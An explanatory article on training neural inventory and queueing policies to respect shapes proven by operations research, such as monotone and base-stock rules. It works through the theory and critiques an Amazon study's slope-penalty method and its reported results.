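# Training neural policies to keep the known shape of the optimal policy

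## What a policy shape is and how theory proves one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying them, in reality or in simulation, and shifting towards those that earned more reward. The program's decision rule, which maps the current situation to an action, is called a *policy*. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, which can represent almost any rule, including absurd ones.

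Operations research, the mathematics of running warehouses, queues and communication channels, has studied the same kind of decision since the middle of the twentieth century. The exact best policy is often too hard to compute, so much of the theory describes what it looks like. For example, a shop should order less when it has more stock. A server with a slow and a fast speed should switch to the fast one when the queue gets long enough, and stay there if the queue grows further. A *policy shape* is a property of the best policy that one can prove without computing the policy. The practical question is whether a network that keeps the known shape trains faster, or makes better decisions, than an unconstrained network. A small worked problem shows where such shapes come from.

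### A shop with one product

Every evening a shopkeeper counts the stock x of a single product and orders a quantity a, which arrives overnight. Demand the next day is a random amount D, so the next evening's count is x + a − D. A negative count means that customers are waiting for goods. Feinberg (2016), in *Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control*, divides each day's cost into three parts: a fixed charge K for placing any order, a price c per unit, and a charge h for stock left over or customers left waiting. The function h is convex, so each further unit of surplus, or of shortage, costs at least as much as the one before.

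The state is the count x, the action is the order a, and the reward r(x, a) is the negative of the day's expected cost. Tomorrow's state depends only on today's state, today's order and chance, so the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy assigns an order to every count. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor ρ between 0 and 1 weights tomorrow's reward a little less than today's.

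Most of the theory runs on the Q-function. Q(x, a) is the expected total reward of ordering a tonight, with stock x, and acting as well as possible on every later evening. V(x) is the value of the state itself, the highest Q(x, a) over all orders. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + ρ · E[V(x + a − D)], where V(x) = max Q(x, a) over all a

E stands for the average over the possible demands. If the shop closes after a known last day, the equation yields the best policy by arithmetic. On the last evening only one day remains, so Q is that day's reward. The best entry for each state gives V, which goes into the equation for the evening before, and so on backwards. This is dynamic programming. It works well for one product, but *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) points out that realistic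 inventory problems have so many state variables that the arithmetic becomes intractable. Neural networks can be used for these larger problems.

### Why the best order moves in one direction

Suppose a shopkeeper is placing an order on the last evening. Each unit costs 2 to order, with no fixed charge. Each unit left over costs 4, each customer left waiting costs 12, and demand is 0, 1, 2 or 3 units with equal probability. If the shopkeeper has one unit in stock and orders one more, the order costs 2 and the shop opens with two units. The day ends with two units left over (cost 8), one unit left over (cost 4), no units left over and no one waiting (cost 0), or one customer waiting (cost 12). These costs average 6, so Q(1, 1) = −(2 + 6) = −8. The table gives Q for the other cases, calculated the same way. It lists states by how far the stock is below three units, so a higher state means less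 stock.

| Stock | Gap | Q, order 0 | Q, order 1 | Q, order 2 | Q, order 3 | Gain from 1st unit | Gain from 2nd unit | Gain from 3rd unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | **−6** | −12 | −18 | −24 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| 2 | 1 | **−6** | −8 | −14 | −20 | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| 1 | 2 | −10 | **−8** | −10 | −16 | +2 | −2 | −6 |
| 0 | 3 | −18 | −12 | **−10** | −12 | +6 | +2 | −2 |

The best orders, in bold, are 0, 0, 1 and 2 as the gap widens. They never fall because the values in each of the three right-hand columns never fall from top to bottom. Each column shows how much one more unit adds to Q.

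This is the condition of *increasing differences*. For any higher state x̄ > x and any larger action ā > a,

Q(x̄, ā) − Q(x̄, a) ≥ Q(x, ā) − Q(x, a)

In words, the advantage of a larger action over a smaller one never shrinks as the state rises. (When states and actions are whole numbers, it is enough to check neighbours, as the table does, because a large step is a sum of small ones.) Under this condition, by Topkis's monotonicity theorem, some best action does not fall as the state rises. To prove this, let a be a best action in state x and b any smaller action, so Q(x, a) − Q(x, b) ≥ 0. In a higher state x̄ the difference is at least as large, so Q(x̄, a) − Q(x̄, b) ≥ 0 as well. No action below a beats a in x̄, so some best action there is a or larger.

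Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, proves the theorem for costs, where the signs flip and the condition is called submodularity. The theorem depends only on the differences in value between actions, so it doesn't matter that the value of ordering nothing falls from −6 to −18 in the table as the shelf empties.

### Carrying the property backwards

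On the last evening, Q contains only one day's reward. On every earlier evening, it also contains the expected value of later days, and a proof must show that this part has increasing differences too. The proof therefore needs some property of V that dynamic programming preserves from each evening to the one before.

The textbook proof uses four assumptions, which *Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process* (Krishnamurthy, 2022) states in terms of rewards. The first two are that, for any fixed action, the one-day reward rises with the state, and a higher state makes the next state more likely to be above any given level. The third is that the one-day reward has increasing differences, and the fourth is that the probability of the next state being above any given level does too. If there is a last day, any final reward must also rise with the state.

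The proof uses backward induction. Suppose tomorrow's V rises with the state. A higher state today makes higher states tomorrow more likely, so the expected value of tomorrow's V rises with today's state. Today's reward rises too, and so does today's Q for each action. Today's V is the maximum of Q over actions, so it also rises, which completes the induction step. The expected value of tomorrow's V equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the probabilities of landing above each level. Each weight is the increase in V at that level, which is never negative because V rises. The expected value therefore has increasing differences because the probabilities do. Today's reward has increasing differences by assumption, so Q has them as well, and Topkis's theorem then gives an optimal policy that rises with the state.

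The shop does not meet these assumptions. With no order on the last evening its reward is −18, −10, −6, −6 and −10 as stock goes from 0 to 4: too little stock loses money and so does too much. What passes from evening to evening here is convexity. Write y = x + a for the stock after ordering and v for the lowest expected cost from the next evening on. With no fixed charge, tonight's total cost is G(y) − c·x, where

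G(y) = c·y + E[h(y − D)] + ρ · E[v(y − D)]

If v is convex then so is G, which has a lowest point S. The shopkeeper should order up to S when the stock x is below S, and otherwise order nothing. The resulting cost is a straight line in x that falls at rate c up to S, and G(x) − c·x beyond it. This cost is also convex, so the argument repeats for the evening before. In the numerical example, G on the last evening is 18, 12, 10, 12 and 18 for y from 0 to 4. One evening earlier, without discounting, it is 31, 23, 19, 19.5 and 25.5. G is lowest at y = 2 on both evenings, so the target is two units each time. *Discrete Convexity and Stochastic Approximation for Cross-layer On-off Transmission Control* (2014) uses the same argument for a radio transmitter with a queue of packets, where a convex V makes Q submodular, which in turn makes V convex again.

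A fixed charge breaks the chain. With K = 5 on the last evening, an empty shop should order two units (cost 15, against 18 for waiting) but a shop with one unit should wait (cost 10, against 13). The lowest cost at stock −1, 0, 1 and 2 is then 17, 15, 10 and 6. One more unit in stock saves 2, then 5, then 4, and a convex cost cannot have savings that grow like this. Scarf's remedy, as Feinberg recounts, was a weaker property called K-convexity, in which a function may rise above the straight line between two of its points by a limited amount:

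f((1 − λ)x + λy) ≤ (1 − λ)f(x) + λf(y) + λK, for x ≤ y and λ between 0 and 1

This property does carry over from one evening to the next, and it is enough to prove that the shop should wait until stock is low and then order up to a fixed level.

These proofs hold only under certain conditions, which matter later because a network that must keep a shape will keep it even when the shape is wrong. The wait-then-refill rule may not be optimal if supply has a cap. It can also fail when the waiting cost is low relative to the unit price. If waiting costs 1 a day and a unit costs 2, leaving a customer waiting forever costs 1/(1 − ρ) in total. This is less than 2 whenever the discount factor ρ is below 0.5, so a shopkeeper who discounts that heavily would do better never to serve that customer. Feinberg gives the general cut-off for the discount factor as one minus the ratio of waiting cost to price.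 In the numerical shop the cut-off is 1 − 12/2 = −5, so the rule holds for every discount factor.

A rising V is not enough to make a threshold rule optimal either. *Optimal Threshold Type Policies for Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2026) studies a decision maker who chooses whether to activate a process without seeing its state exactly. Future value rises with the decision maker's belief under both choices, but the difference between two rising quantities can still go up and down, so a threshold rule needs further conditions.

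The textbook assumptions are often stronger than necessary, so an optimal policy can have the shape even when a check of increasing differences fails. Krishnamurthy constructs an example with four states and three actions in which moving from the smallest action to the middle one changes the immediate reward by −8, 6, 1 and 4 in successive states. The fall from 6 to 1 violates increasing differences, yet the optimal policy is monotone. The change in reward still switches sign only once, from negative to positive. Krishnamurthy's weaker condition compares only neighbouring actions. It requires the gain from the larger action in a higher state to be at least some positive multiple of the gain in a lower state, and the multiple must not decrease as the action increases.

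### What the shapes look like

*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) states the theorem that, when the optimal policy is monotone, if the best action is the same in two states, one above the other, it is the same in every state between them. Otherwise the policy would have to rise and come back down. When the state is a single number, the states that share an action therefore form one interval, and a policy with A actions switches at most A − 1 times. A two-action policy over 1,000 states is described by a single threshold, which binary search can find with ten queries to the optimal policy.

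The theorem is weaker with several state variables because many pairs of states are not comparable. Consider two shelves that each hold zero or one unit, and a policy that takes action 0 when both are empty, action 2 when both are full, and action 1 otherwise. This policy is monotone, but the two states with action 1 are opposite corners, so the region for that action is not connected. Pokou claims connected regions and threshold functions in the general case, but assumes both increasing differences and submodularity of the same Q-function. These are the same inequality in opposite directions, so together they force equality, and the best action then does not depend on the state. The interval result is sound, since it needs only the monotone policy.

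The simplest shape is the *threshold policy*, which takes one action below a certain level of a state variable and another above it. *To Control or not to Control* (2026) proves that such a policy is optimal for a server that can run at a slow rate μ₁ or, for an extra running cost, at a fast rate μ₂. The slow rate is optimal as long as having one fewer customer in the queue is worth no more than the extra cost divided by μ₂ − μ₁. Because the cost of congestion is convex in the queue length, the value of removing a customer never falls as the queue grows, so the optimal policy switches from slow to fast at most once. A similar theorem covers wireless sensor scheduling.

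Where the level depends on a second variable, the step becomes a *switching curve*. *Optimal routing in two-queue polling systems* (2016) studies an arriving customer who chooses between the queue being served, with i people in it, and another queue with j people. A curve h(i) that never falls as i grows separates the two choices, and the customer should join the queue being served when j > h(i).

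Without a fixed charge, the shop follows a *base-stock policy*. Plotted against stock, the order falls by one unit for each unit in stock until it reaches zero at the target S, and it stays at zero beyond that. With a fixed charge, the rule becomes an *(s, S) policy*, which waits until stock falls to a trigger level s and then orders up to S. (Feinberg's convention is to order only when stock is strictly below s.) Its plot is the same falling line, but it drops suddenly to zero just above s. In the numerical shop with K = 5, the last evening's rule has s = 0 and S = 2, and the rule one evening earlier has s = 1 and S = 3. Both kinds of policy still hold under a fixed delivery delay if customers wait for their goods and the shopkeeper counts units already on order as stock. When deliveries take weeks and customers who find the shelf empty go elsewhere, these rules generally fail, and the proven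 results are weaker, such as bounds on how steeply the order may fall as stock rises.

### Three ways to train the network

A neural policy starts with random weights and has none of these shapes. Three training methods for giving it one recur in the literature, and they differ in what determines the direction of the weight updates.

*Actor-critic methods* train two networks. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which a critic network estimates Q(x, a) and an actor network outputs the action. Each day of experience leaves a record of stock, order, reward and next stock. Training moves the critic's estimate towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using the actor's choice in place of the best next order. It then changes the actor's weights in the direction that raises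 the critic's estimate, which is the slope of Q in the action times the slope of the action in the weights. The method draws random samples from a buffer of old records, computes targets with slowly updated copies of both networks, and adds random noise to the actions for exploration. Without the slow copies, learning was very poor in many of the paper's simulated physics tasks. DDPG is *off-policy*, meaning the records may come from any policy, including a shopkeeper's past orders. Its weakness is that the actor follows the critic's slope even where the critic is wrong.

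*Clipped policy gradients* don't need that slope. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy is random and gives every order a probability at each stock level. After a batch of simulated days, the algorithm estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected from that state, and raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage. Large changes based on one batch can ruin the policy, so the objective stops rewarding increases in the ratio of new to old probability beyond 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. For example, if the policy ordered one unit with probability 0.20 and that order had a positive advantage, the objective gives no further reward for raising the probability above 0.24 in that round. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores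 scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective without any limit averaged −0.39. PPO needs fresh experience from the current policy for each round of updates, so a simulator is almost required.

*Differentiable simulators* rely on two features of inventory problems. Tomorrow's stock is x + a − D, a formula with a known slope, and customers' demand does not depend on the shop's orders. One can therefore replay a recorded history of demand under any policy, add up the cost, and apply the chain rule backwards through all the days to find how each weight affects the total. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) calls this hindsight differentiable policy optimization. The method needs no critic, which removes one source of error. According to *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (2026), its gradients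 are typically less noisy than those of methods that reinforce random actions, especially when costs arrive late, and the policy can be deterministic in training, as it will be in use. *DeepStock* (2026), which compares all three methods for inventory, likewise describes this one as taking its gradient from the loss on the entire trajectory. The method does require a known, smooth model. A fixed ordering charge is awkward because it makes the cost jump, and a jump has no useful slope.

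### Imposing a shape, and what it might buy

Training can use a proven shape in four ways. A shape penalty is a term in the training objective that grows as the network departs from the shape, so it discourages violations but does not prevent them. Action remapping has the network output a meaningful quantity, such as a target stock level, and a fixed formula computes the order from it. With a built-in shape, the network's design guarantees the shape for every setting of its weights. Guided exploration uses the shape to choose which actions to try during training.

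*Beyond Freshness and Semantics* (2026) gives a small example of guided exploration in sending status updates over an unreliable channel. Theory rules out transmitting in one region of states, so the algorithm fixes the action there, which removes roughly half of all state–action pairs. The algorithm also concentrates its random trials near the threshold. It does not force the learned policy to have the full threshold form, so that policy may still be suboptimal.

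That case is about *sample efficiency*, how much data or simulated experience a method needs to reach a given performance. This is one of several gains that a shape might bring, and one can come without the others. The case rests on the counting argument above, that one threshold is less to learn than a thousand separate decisions. That argument somewhat overstates the shape's advantage, because a learner cannot query the best policy and must judge each action from noisy rewards.

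A second possible gain is less tuning of learning rates, noise levels and other training settings. The size of this gain depends heavily on the training method. Maggiar and colleagues say that with a differentiable simulator the learning rate is essentially the only setting, which leaves little for a shape to improve, whereas DDPG has many more settings. A shape penalty also adds a setting, the weight on the penalty, so it may increase the tuning it was meant to reduce.

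A shape constraint can also improve decisions in states missing from the training data. Suppose the training data contain stock levels from 0 to 20 and a delivery error leaves the shop with 60. An unconstrained network may output anything at 60, but a network whose order cannot rise as stock rises will order no more than it does at 20. The constraint helps only with the variables it covers, so it does not protect against a sudden change in demand patterns. It also depends on the theorem being right for the problem. In the shop with capped supply, the network would apply the mistaken rule in new states too. Maggiar and colleagues report that using known structure made performance outside the training data more robust in an example with realistic demand.

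Readability is the hardest of these to measure. A buyer can check the instruction "restock to two" against experience. With a network built to be monotone, the buyer knows only that the order falls as stock rises, not by how much or from what level. Remapping the action makes the policy more readable, because the network then outputs a stock level.

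## Amazon's inventory policies: a penalty on wrong slopes

A shape penalty is the easiest of these methods to add to an existing training run, because it changes the objective but not the network or the simulator. Maggiar and colleagues at Amazon tried one on inventory problems in 2025. They first checked how much of the known shape a network learns without a penalty, since a policy that already has the shape doesn't need one.

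### What a network learns unaided

The group trained small networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, through a differentiable simulator on 40,000 invented products, each with its own price, costs and random demand. The network's inputs were the stock, the price and costs, and the last 32 periods of demand, but not the distribution that generated the demand. Its output was an order. The group then tested the policy on 100,000 new products for 500 periods. Most of the problems assume *lost sales*, meaning that a customer who finds the shelf empty goes elsewhere, whereas customers in the worked example above wait. Lost sales are harder to analyse but closer to what happens in real shops. Maggiar and colleagues cite research in which only about 17% of customers would put off a purchase.

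With immediate delivery and no fixed charge, the best rule is a base-stock policy, and the network learned one. For three random products, the researchers varied the stock and plotted the order. The plots were almost perfect lines with a slope of −1, although the training objective included no base-stock target. Training on only three products also produced a rule of roughly this form, but with poor targets. The policy trained on all 40,000 products earned 0.41% less than one that used every product's true demand distribution. The paper reports that it earned 4,548.95 per period, exactly the same as a policy that was given the same 32 observations and the family of the demand distribution but not its parameters. Two different policies are very unlikely to agree to the second decimal over 50 million simulated periods, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

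With two suppliers, one cheap and slow and the other expensive and fast, the network must choose an order from each. If the slow supplier takes just one period longer and customers wait, the exact optimum is known from theory. The shop orders from the fast supplier to reach a lower target and from the slow supplier to reach a higher one. The learned policy came close to this pattern and earned 0.36% less than the optimum. Dynamic programming cannot handle the version with lost sales and a larger difference between the two delays. In that version, with a two-period delay for the fast supplier, the network did 0.35% worse than the two-target rule when the slow supplier took four periods and 1.68% better when it took nine. As the slow supplier's delay grew, the network's orders from it approached a constant amount, as theory predicts for very long delays.

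The results were similar on two other problems. For goods that spoil after two to seven periods, the network stayed within 0.75% of the best base-stock rule for each product. When the shop could return stock to the supplier, the network learned to order up to one level and return anything above another.

The faults appeared when deliveries took several periods and unmet demand was lost, a problem with no simple optimal rule. The network earned more reward than a base-stock policy, by 0.79% when delivery took two periods and by 5.68% when it took seven. This comparison somewhat favors the network, because the base-stock targets were the ones that are right when customers wait. But in plots for individual products, the order sometimes went up as the stock went up, which never happens under the optimal policy. This mostly happened away from the states that the policy visits in a steady run.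 The visited states cluster in a small region, and training corrects the network only there, so wrong orders in states that never come up don't reduce the reward. They start to reduce it when demand shifts. Buyers at the company may also distrust a program that orders more when there is more stock.

### How steeply an order may fall

Suppose an order takes L periods to arrive. The state must then list what is on the shelf, x₀, and what is on its way: x₁ units arrive next period, x₂ the period after, and so on up to the newest order, x_{L−1}. Write m₀, m₁ and so on for the slopes of the policy, so that m₁ is the change in tonight's order for each extra unit due next period. With lost sales, the slopes of the optimal policy satisfy

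−1 ≤ m_{L−1} ≤ … ≤ m₁ ≤ m₀ ≤ 0

An extra unit anywhere in the system never raises the order and never lowers it by more than one unit. The order reacts most strongly to the units that the shop ordered most recently.

A small example shows why. Suppose the shop has one unit on the shelf and nothing on its way, and three customers come tomorrow. It ends the day empty, as it would if it had started with two units. The second unit would earn money but add nothing to the stock left when tonight's order arrives, so tonight's order need not shrink by a whole unit. If unserved customers were willing to wait, the second unit would count in full, because the shop would end the day with one customer waiting instead of two. A unit that arrives later has fewer chances to sell before tonight's order arrives, so it is a better substitute for a newly ordered unit.

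Morton proved bounds of this kind in 1969, and Zipkin (2008) gave an easier proof in *On the Structure of Lost-Sales Inventory Models*. The easier proof uses L♮-convexity (read "L-natural") where the argument for the shop with waiting customers used plain convexity. According to Chen (2017), in *L♮-convexity and its applications in operations*, a function f of several variables is L♮-convex exactly when f(v − ξ·(1, …, 1)) is submodular in v and ξ together. Chen's survey gives two theorems for a total cost that is L♮-convex in the state v and the decision u together. First, the cost under the best decision is L♮-convex in v, so the property passes from each evening to the one before. Second, the best u never falls when any component of v rises, and it rises by at most ω when all components rise by ω.

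The slope bounds follow from a change of variables. For a lead time of two, let v₀ = x₀ + x₁ be the total inventory on the shelf and in transit, v₁ = x₁ the newest order, and u = −a the decision, which is the order with its sign reversed. By the second theorem, the order a never increases when v₀ or v₁ rises, and it falls by at most one when both rise by one. An extra unit on the shelf raises only v₀, while an extra unit in transit raises both. So m₁ equals m₀ plus a further effect that is zero or negative, which gives m₁ ≤ m₀ ≤ 0. Because the order falls by at most one when both variables rise by one, m₁ ≥ −1.

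A similar chain of inequalities holds for perishable stock, with the freshest units in place of the newest orders. *On the Optimal Policy Structure in Serial Inventory Systems with Lost Sales* uses the same tool to bound the slopes at every stage of a supply chain in which goods pass from one stage to the next.

Very different policies satisfy all of these bounds. A base-stock policy does, with slopes of −1 below its target. So does a policy that orders the same amount every period whatever the stock, with slopes of 0. This crude rule is good when deliveries are slow. Xin and Goldberg (2014), in *Optimality gap of constant-order policies decays exponentially in the lead time*, proved that its distance from the optimum shrinks exponentially as the lead time grows. Never ordering anything also satisfies the bounds. The bounds can rule out some absurd policies, but the reward has to select a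 good policy from those that remain.

### From bounds to a penalty

The penalty turns each bound into a quantity g that should not be positive. With a lead time of two there are five:

g₁ = m₀, g₂ = m₁, g₃ = −1 − m₀, g₄ = −1 − m₁, g₅ = m₁ − m₀

A bound that holds costs nothing, and a broken one costs the square of the excess. Training then maximises

E[ Σₜ ρᵗ ( rₜ − λ · Σ max(0, g)² ) ]

where rₜ is the reward in period t, ρ is the discount factor, the inner sum runs over the bounds, and the weight λ sets the price of a violation. Automatic differentiation supplies the slopes at every state on the simulated path, so the extra computation is small.

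For example, the network could have wrong slopes in two states on one such path. In the first, m₀ = 0.2 and m₁ = −0.5, so the network orders more when the shelf is fuller. Only g₁ is positive, and the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. In the second, m₀ = −0.8 and m₁ = −0.5. Both slopes lie between −1 and 0, but the order reacts more to a unit on the shelf than to one on its way, so g₅ = 0.3 and the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. Rewards in the lost-sales problems are about 4,400 per period, or 8,800 over the two states. The two penalties together reduce this by 13 when λ = 100 and by 130,000 when λ = 1,000,000.

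The gradient of a squared term is twice the excess, so it shrinks with the violation. In the second state it pushes m₁ down and m₀ up equally, and the two slopes would meet at −0.65 if nothing else acted on them. Even at the largest λ, a slope of +0.001 adds a penalty of only 1 per period, so small violations can remain.

The paper prints two of these inequalities with the wrong sign. Every g must be at most zero, but the paper sets g = −m for the upper bound and g = m + 1 for the lower one. Together these would require a slope that is both at least 0 and at most −1, which is impossible. The correct forms for the bounds m ≤ 0 and −1 ≤ m are g = m and g = −1 − m, as above. (The inequality that orders the slopes is printed correctly.) Code that copies the printed formulas would push every slope toward −½, because for slopes between −1 and 0 the penalty is m² + (m + 1)², which is smallest there.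 The experiments probably used the right signs, since an unavoidable penalty with a weight of a million would have overwhelmed the rewards, which barely changed.

Maggiar and colleagues considered two alternatives to the penalty. A network that is monotone by design, like the one in the queueing case below, guarantees m ≤ 0 but not the lower bound or the ranking of the slopes, and they consider such networks either less expressive or hard to train. Having the network output a target stock, as Alibaba does in *DeepStock*, improved their results in the simple problem with immediate delivery. They call that design fragile because a minor change in the problem can make the base-stock form wrong. A penalty can encode any inequality about slopes known from theory. For example, the optimal order quantity also rises with the selling price and falls with the purchase cost, though the experiments did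 not include these two conditions.

### States that training never visits

The penalty applies only at states that occur in the simulated runs, where the reward already corrects the network. It affects other states indirectly, because the same weights compute the order at every stock level. A correction at 50 units in stock also changes the order at 5,000, usually for the better.

This can fail because the network's hidden units are exponential linear units, which are nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly constant for large negative ones. Far from the training data, the order is therefore nearly linear in the stock, with a slope that depends on which units are active there. Some of those units may hardly have been active during training, so neither the reward nor the penalty would have corrected them much.

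Training starts each run from a random amount of stock, which spreads out the visited states. The penalty could also cover states that training doesn't visit, because the general form of the objective allows states from any distribution. As Maggiar and colleagues note, Liu and colleagues did this for monotone regression in 2020, drawing points uniformly from the whole domain, which has to be bounded. They wanted to certify to what extent the network is monotone throughout that domain.

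Uniform sampling also has a drawback, which grows with the lead time. Suppose the states that matter cover a tenth of the range of each stock variable. With a lead time of five, they fill one part in 100,000 of the sampled box. Nearly all the sampled points then describe situations that no shop will meet, and a penalty there uses up the network's capacity with little benefit. A mixture of visited and uniformly sampled states seems a natural compromise, but the paper tests only visited states. Its contour plots for a few products look much closer to the shape that theory requires when the penalty is used, but it doesn't report how many violations remain.

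### An older penalty that covers every state

Maggiar and colleagues trace monotonicity penalties back to *Monotonicity Hints*, a 1996 paper by Sill and Abu-Mostafa on fitting functions to data. In decision problems, a close forerunner is the method of Mattila, Rojas and colleagues (2017), in *Computing monotone policies for Markov decision processes*, for MDPs small enough that a computer can list every state. Let μ(x) be the average action in state x under a policy that should rise with x. Their penalty is

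λ · Σ max(0, μ(x) − μ(x + 1))

summed over all neighbouring states and all periods. It charges for every fall in a policy that ought to rise. The same term appears in a statistical method called nearly-isotonic regression, from which they took it. Unlike a squared penalty, it pushes just as hard on a small violation as on a large one, so it can remove violations completely.

Adding the term to an exact solution method is awkward. An MDP can be written as a linear programme whose unknowns are the probabilities of being in a state and taking an action there, but the average action in a state is a ratio of these unknowns, so including it makes the programme nonlinear. Mattila and colleagues instead alternate between ten iterations of a general-purpose solver on the exact programme and five steps on a simplified problem that includes the penalty and holds the state probabilities fixed. The penalised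 steps shrink over the run, so the exact programme determines the final result. They give an informal argument for convergence, not a full proof.

Their main test used one random MDP with 10 states, 3 actions and 365 periods. The solver has one tuning parameter, and nobody knows its best value in advance. The table shows how many iterations each method needed to satisfy the constraints within a small tolerance.

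| Solver parameter | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 137 |
| 5 | 68 | 71 |
| 10 | 82 | 94 |
| 30 | 169 | 77 |
| 50 | 246 | 79 |
| 100 | over 250 | 143 |

The penalty did not help when the parameter was well chosen, and it made things worse when the parameter was too small. When the parameter was too large, the penalty cut the iterations by half or more, so here the known shape made training more tolerant of overly large values. One small problem is weak evidence, but the result fits the earlier point that the size of this gain depends on the training method. Amazon's differentiable simulator needed little tuning, so any benefit there had to come from something else.

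New papers still use penalties of this kind. *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Two-Echelon Inventory Control* (Modi, Mehta and colleagues) combines monotonicity constraints with imitation of an existing policy for a two-level supply chain.

### Steady demand, then Christmas and an earthquake

Maggiar and colleagues first retrained the policies for lost sales and slow deliveries, with lead times from two to seven periods and λ from 100 to 1,000,000. Demand followed the same fixed patterns in testing as in training. They had not expected a gain here, since an unpenalised network can closely fit states that recur in training. The change in average reward ranged from −0.26% to +0.07%, with the largest loss at the longest lead time and heaviest penalty. Heavy penalties slowed learning, and all runs stopped after 1,000 passes through the data, which probably explains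 part of that loss. The results also answer the earlier worry that a penalty adds a setting to tune, since the choice of λ hardly affected reward across a ten-thousandfold range.

The harder test took its demand from about 33,000 weekly sales series, recorded at 54 stores of Corporación Favorita, a grocery chain in Ecuador. The researchers made up the prices and costs. Training covered the first 42 weeks of 2013, which include no Christmas, and 16 of those weeks served only to set up the demand history. Testing covered 30,000 products for 162 weeks, after a similar set-up period from January 2014, and included the Christmas peaks and the jump in sales after the earthquake of April 2016. Orders took five weeks to arrive, and the network got no calendar information. For each of five training sizes, the researchers drew 200 training sets and trained two policies on each, one without the penalty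 and one with λ = 1,000,000.

The slope bounds probably hold for such demand, although the classical proofs assume something simpler. The shop's orders don't influence demand in this simulator, so one can treat the demand history as part of the state, and Chen lists averaging over a random variable among the operations that preserve L♮-convexity.

The table gives the median reward per product and week across the 200 policies.

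| Training products | Median without penalty | Median with penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,119.28 | 2,133.85 | 0.69% |
| 500 | 2,180.35 | 2,183.64 | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 2,198.36 | 2,199.62 | 0.06% |
| 5,000 | 2,229.50 | 2,229.74 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2,240.17 | 2,240.19 | 0.00% |

The penalty helps a typical run only a little, and more data would help more. Going from 100 products to 500 raises the median without the penalty by 2.9%, about four times the gain from the penalty at 100 products. At 10,000 products the penalty makes no difference to the median.

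Without the penalty, the mean reward was −4.37 billion at 100 training products and about −735,000 at 1,000. The medians were ordinary, but a few of the 200 policies had failed on an enormous scale. In one that the paper examines, the earthquake pushed demand up, the policy ordered heavily, and stock then moved into a range that training had never covered, where the policy ordered more as stock rose. If the order rises by 0.1 for each extra unit in stock, and the delivery delay is ignored, surplus stock grows by a tenth each week and becomes about five million times larger over 162 weeks. The delay slows this growth but does not stop it. For the product that the paper plots, the policies trained with and without the penalty were nearly the same in the usual range of 0 to 300 units. They differed only above that range, where the penalised policy did not keep buying.

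The size of the improvement in the mean is unknown, because the paper's figures for it are wrong. The table of means gives the penalised policies 2,119.28 at 100 products, 2,198.36 at 1,000 and 2,240.17 at 10,000. These are exactly the medians of the *unpenalised* policies in the next table, so someone must have pasted in the wrong row. The abstract of the conference version repeats the claim of robustness without figures that would settle it. (There are smaller slips too. The lead time is five weeks in the set-up and six in the discussion.)

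Some of the evidence is unaffected by this. The percentage gains in the table of medians agree with the medians beside them. The disastrous means without the penalty don't duplicate other figures, and the plots of runaway ordering support them. A histogram for 1,000 training products also shows fewer bad results with the penalty than without it, but the researchers cut it off at a reward of 2,000, so it can't show how bad the worst penalised run was. On this evidence, the penalty makes disastrous runs rarer at small training sizes. We don't know whether it eliminates them, and even one would greatly change a mean over 200 runs.

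The comparison also includes only a penalised network and a plain one. A cap on the order size, or a rule that stops all buying above some large stock level, might have prevented the same runaway orders with less effort. Maggiar and colleagues say they wanted to isolate the effect of the penalty rather than beat a benchmark, which is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the benefit depended on the theory.

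### A fixed ordering charge breaks one of the bounds

None of the problems in these experiments has a fixed charge for placing an order. With such a charge, the current penalty would do harm. The optimal (s, S) policy is monotone, but the order drops from S − s to zero just above s. In the worked shop example with K = 5, the rule for the last evening is to order two units when the shelf is empty and none when one unit is left. One more unit in stock therefore cuts the order by two, but the lower bound allows a cut of at most one.

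The shop can obey the bound in two sensible ways, and each raises its cost in one state. It can order two units when empty and one when one is left. With one left, it then pays the fixed charge for a single unit, and its cost is 13 instead of 10. Or it can order one unit when empty and none when one is left, which costs 17 instead of 15 when the shop is empty.

A network trained with the penalty meets a more complicated version of this. A smooth network has to approximate the drop with a steep ramp. Let J = S − s be the height of the drop, let w be the width of the ramp, and suppose the shop spends a share p of its time at each stock level nearby. The slope on the ramp is −J/w, which exceeds the bound by J/w − 1, and the expected penalty per period is λ times

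p · w · (J/w − 1)² = p · (J − w)² / w

For a drop of 100 units, this comes to 50p when the ramp is 50 units wide, 810p at 10 units and 9,801p at one unit, so the penalty grows as the network gets closer to the right rule. It vanishes only at w = 100, where the ramp has a slope of −1 and the policy has become a base-stock rule that pays the fixed charge for many small orders. A network with a separate yes-or-no output for whether to order would avoid the penalty entirely, because its drop would be a true jump, with a slope of −1 on one side and 0 on the other, and a penalty on derivatives doesn't count the jump itself.

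Batch ordering causes a milder form of the same problem. If goods come only in cases of six, one more unit in stock can cut the order by six. Chen, Liu and colleagues note that L♮-convexity no longer holds in this case. They replace it with a weaker property that only partly describes the optimal policy but still limits how strongly the order can respond to the stock.

With a fixed charge, the obvious fix is to drop the lower bound on the slope and require only that the order not rise with the stock. The (s, S) policy meets this requirement everywhere, so the penalty would no longer pull the network away from it. The jump in cost would still complicate training, but the remaining penalty would act on slopes above zero, which caused the runaway orders in the grocery test.

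## Saving over a lifetime: a shape penalty checked against the exact solution

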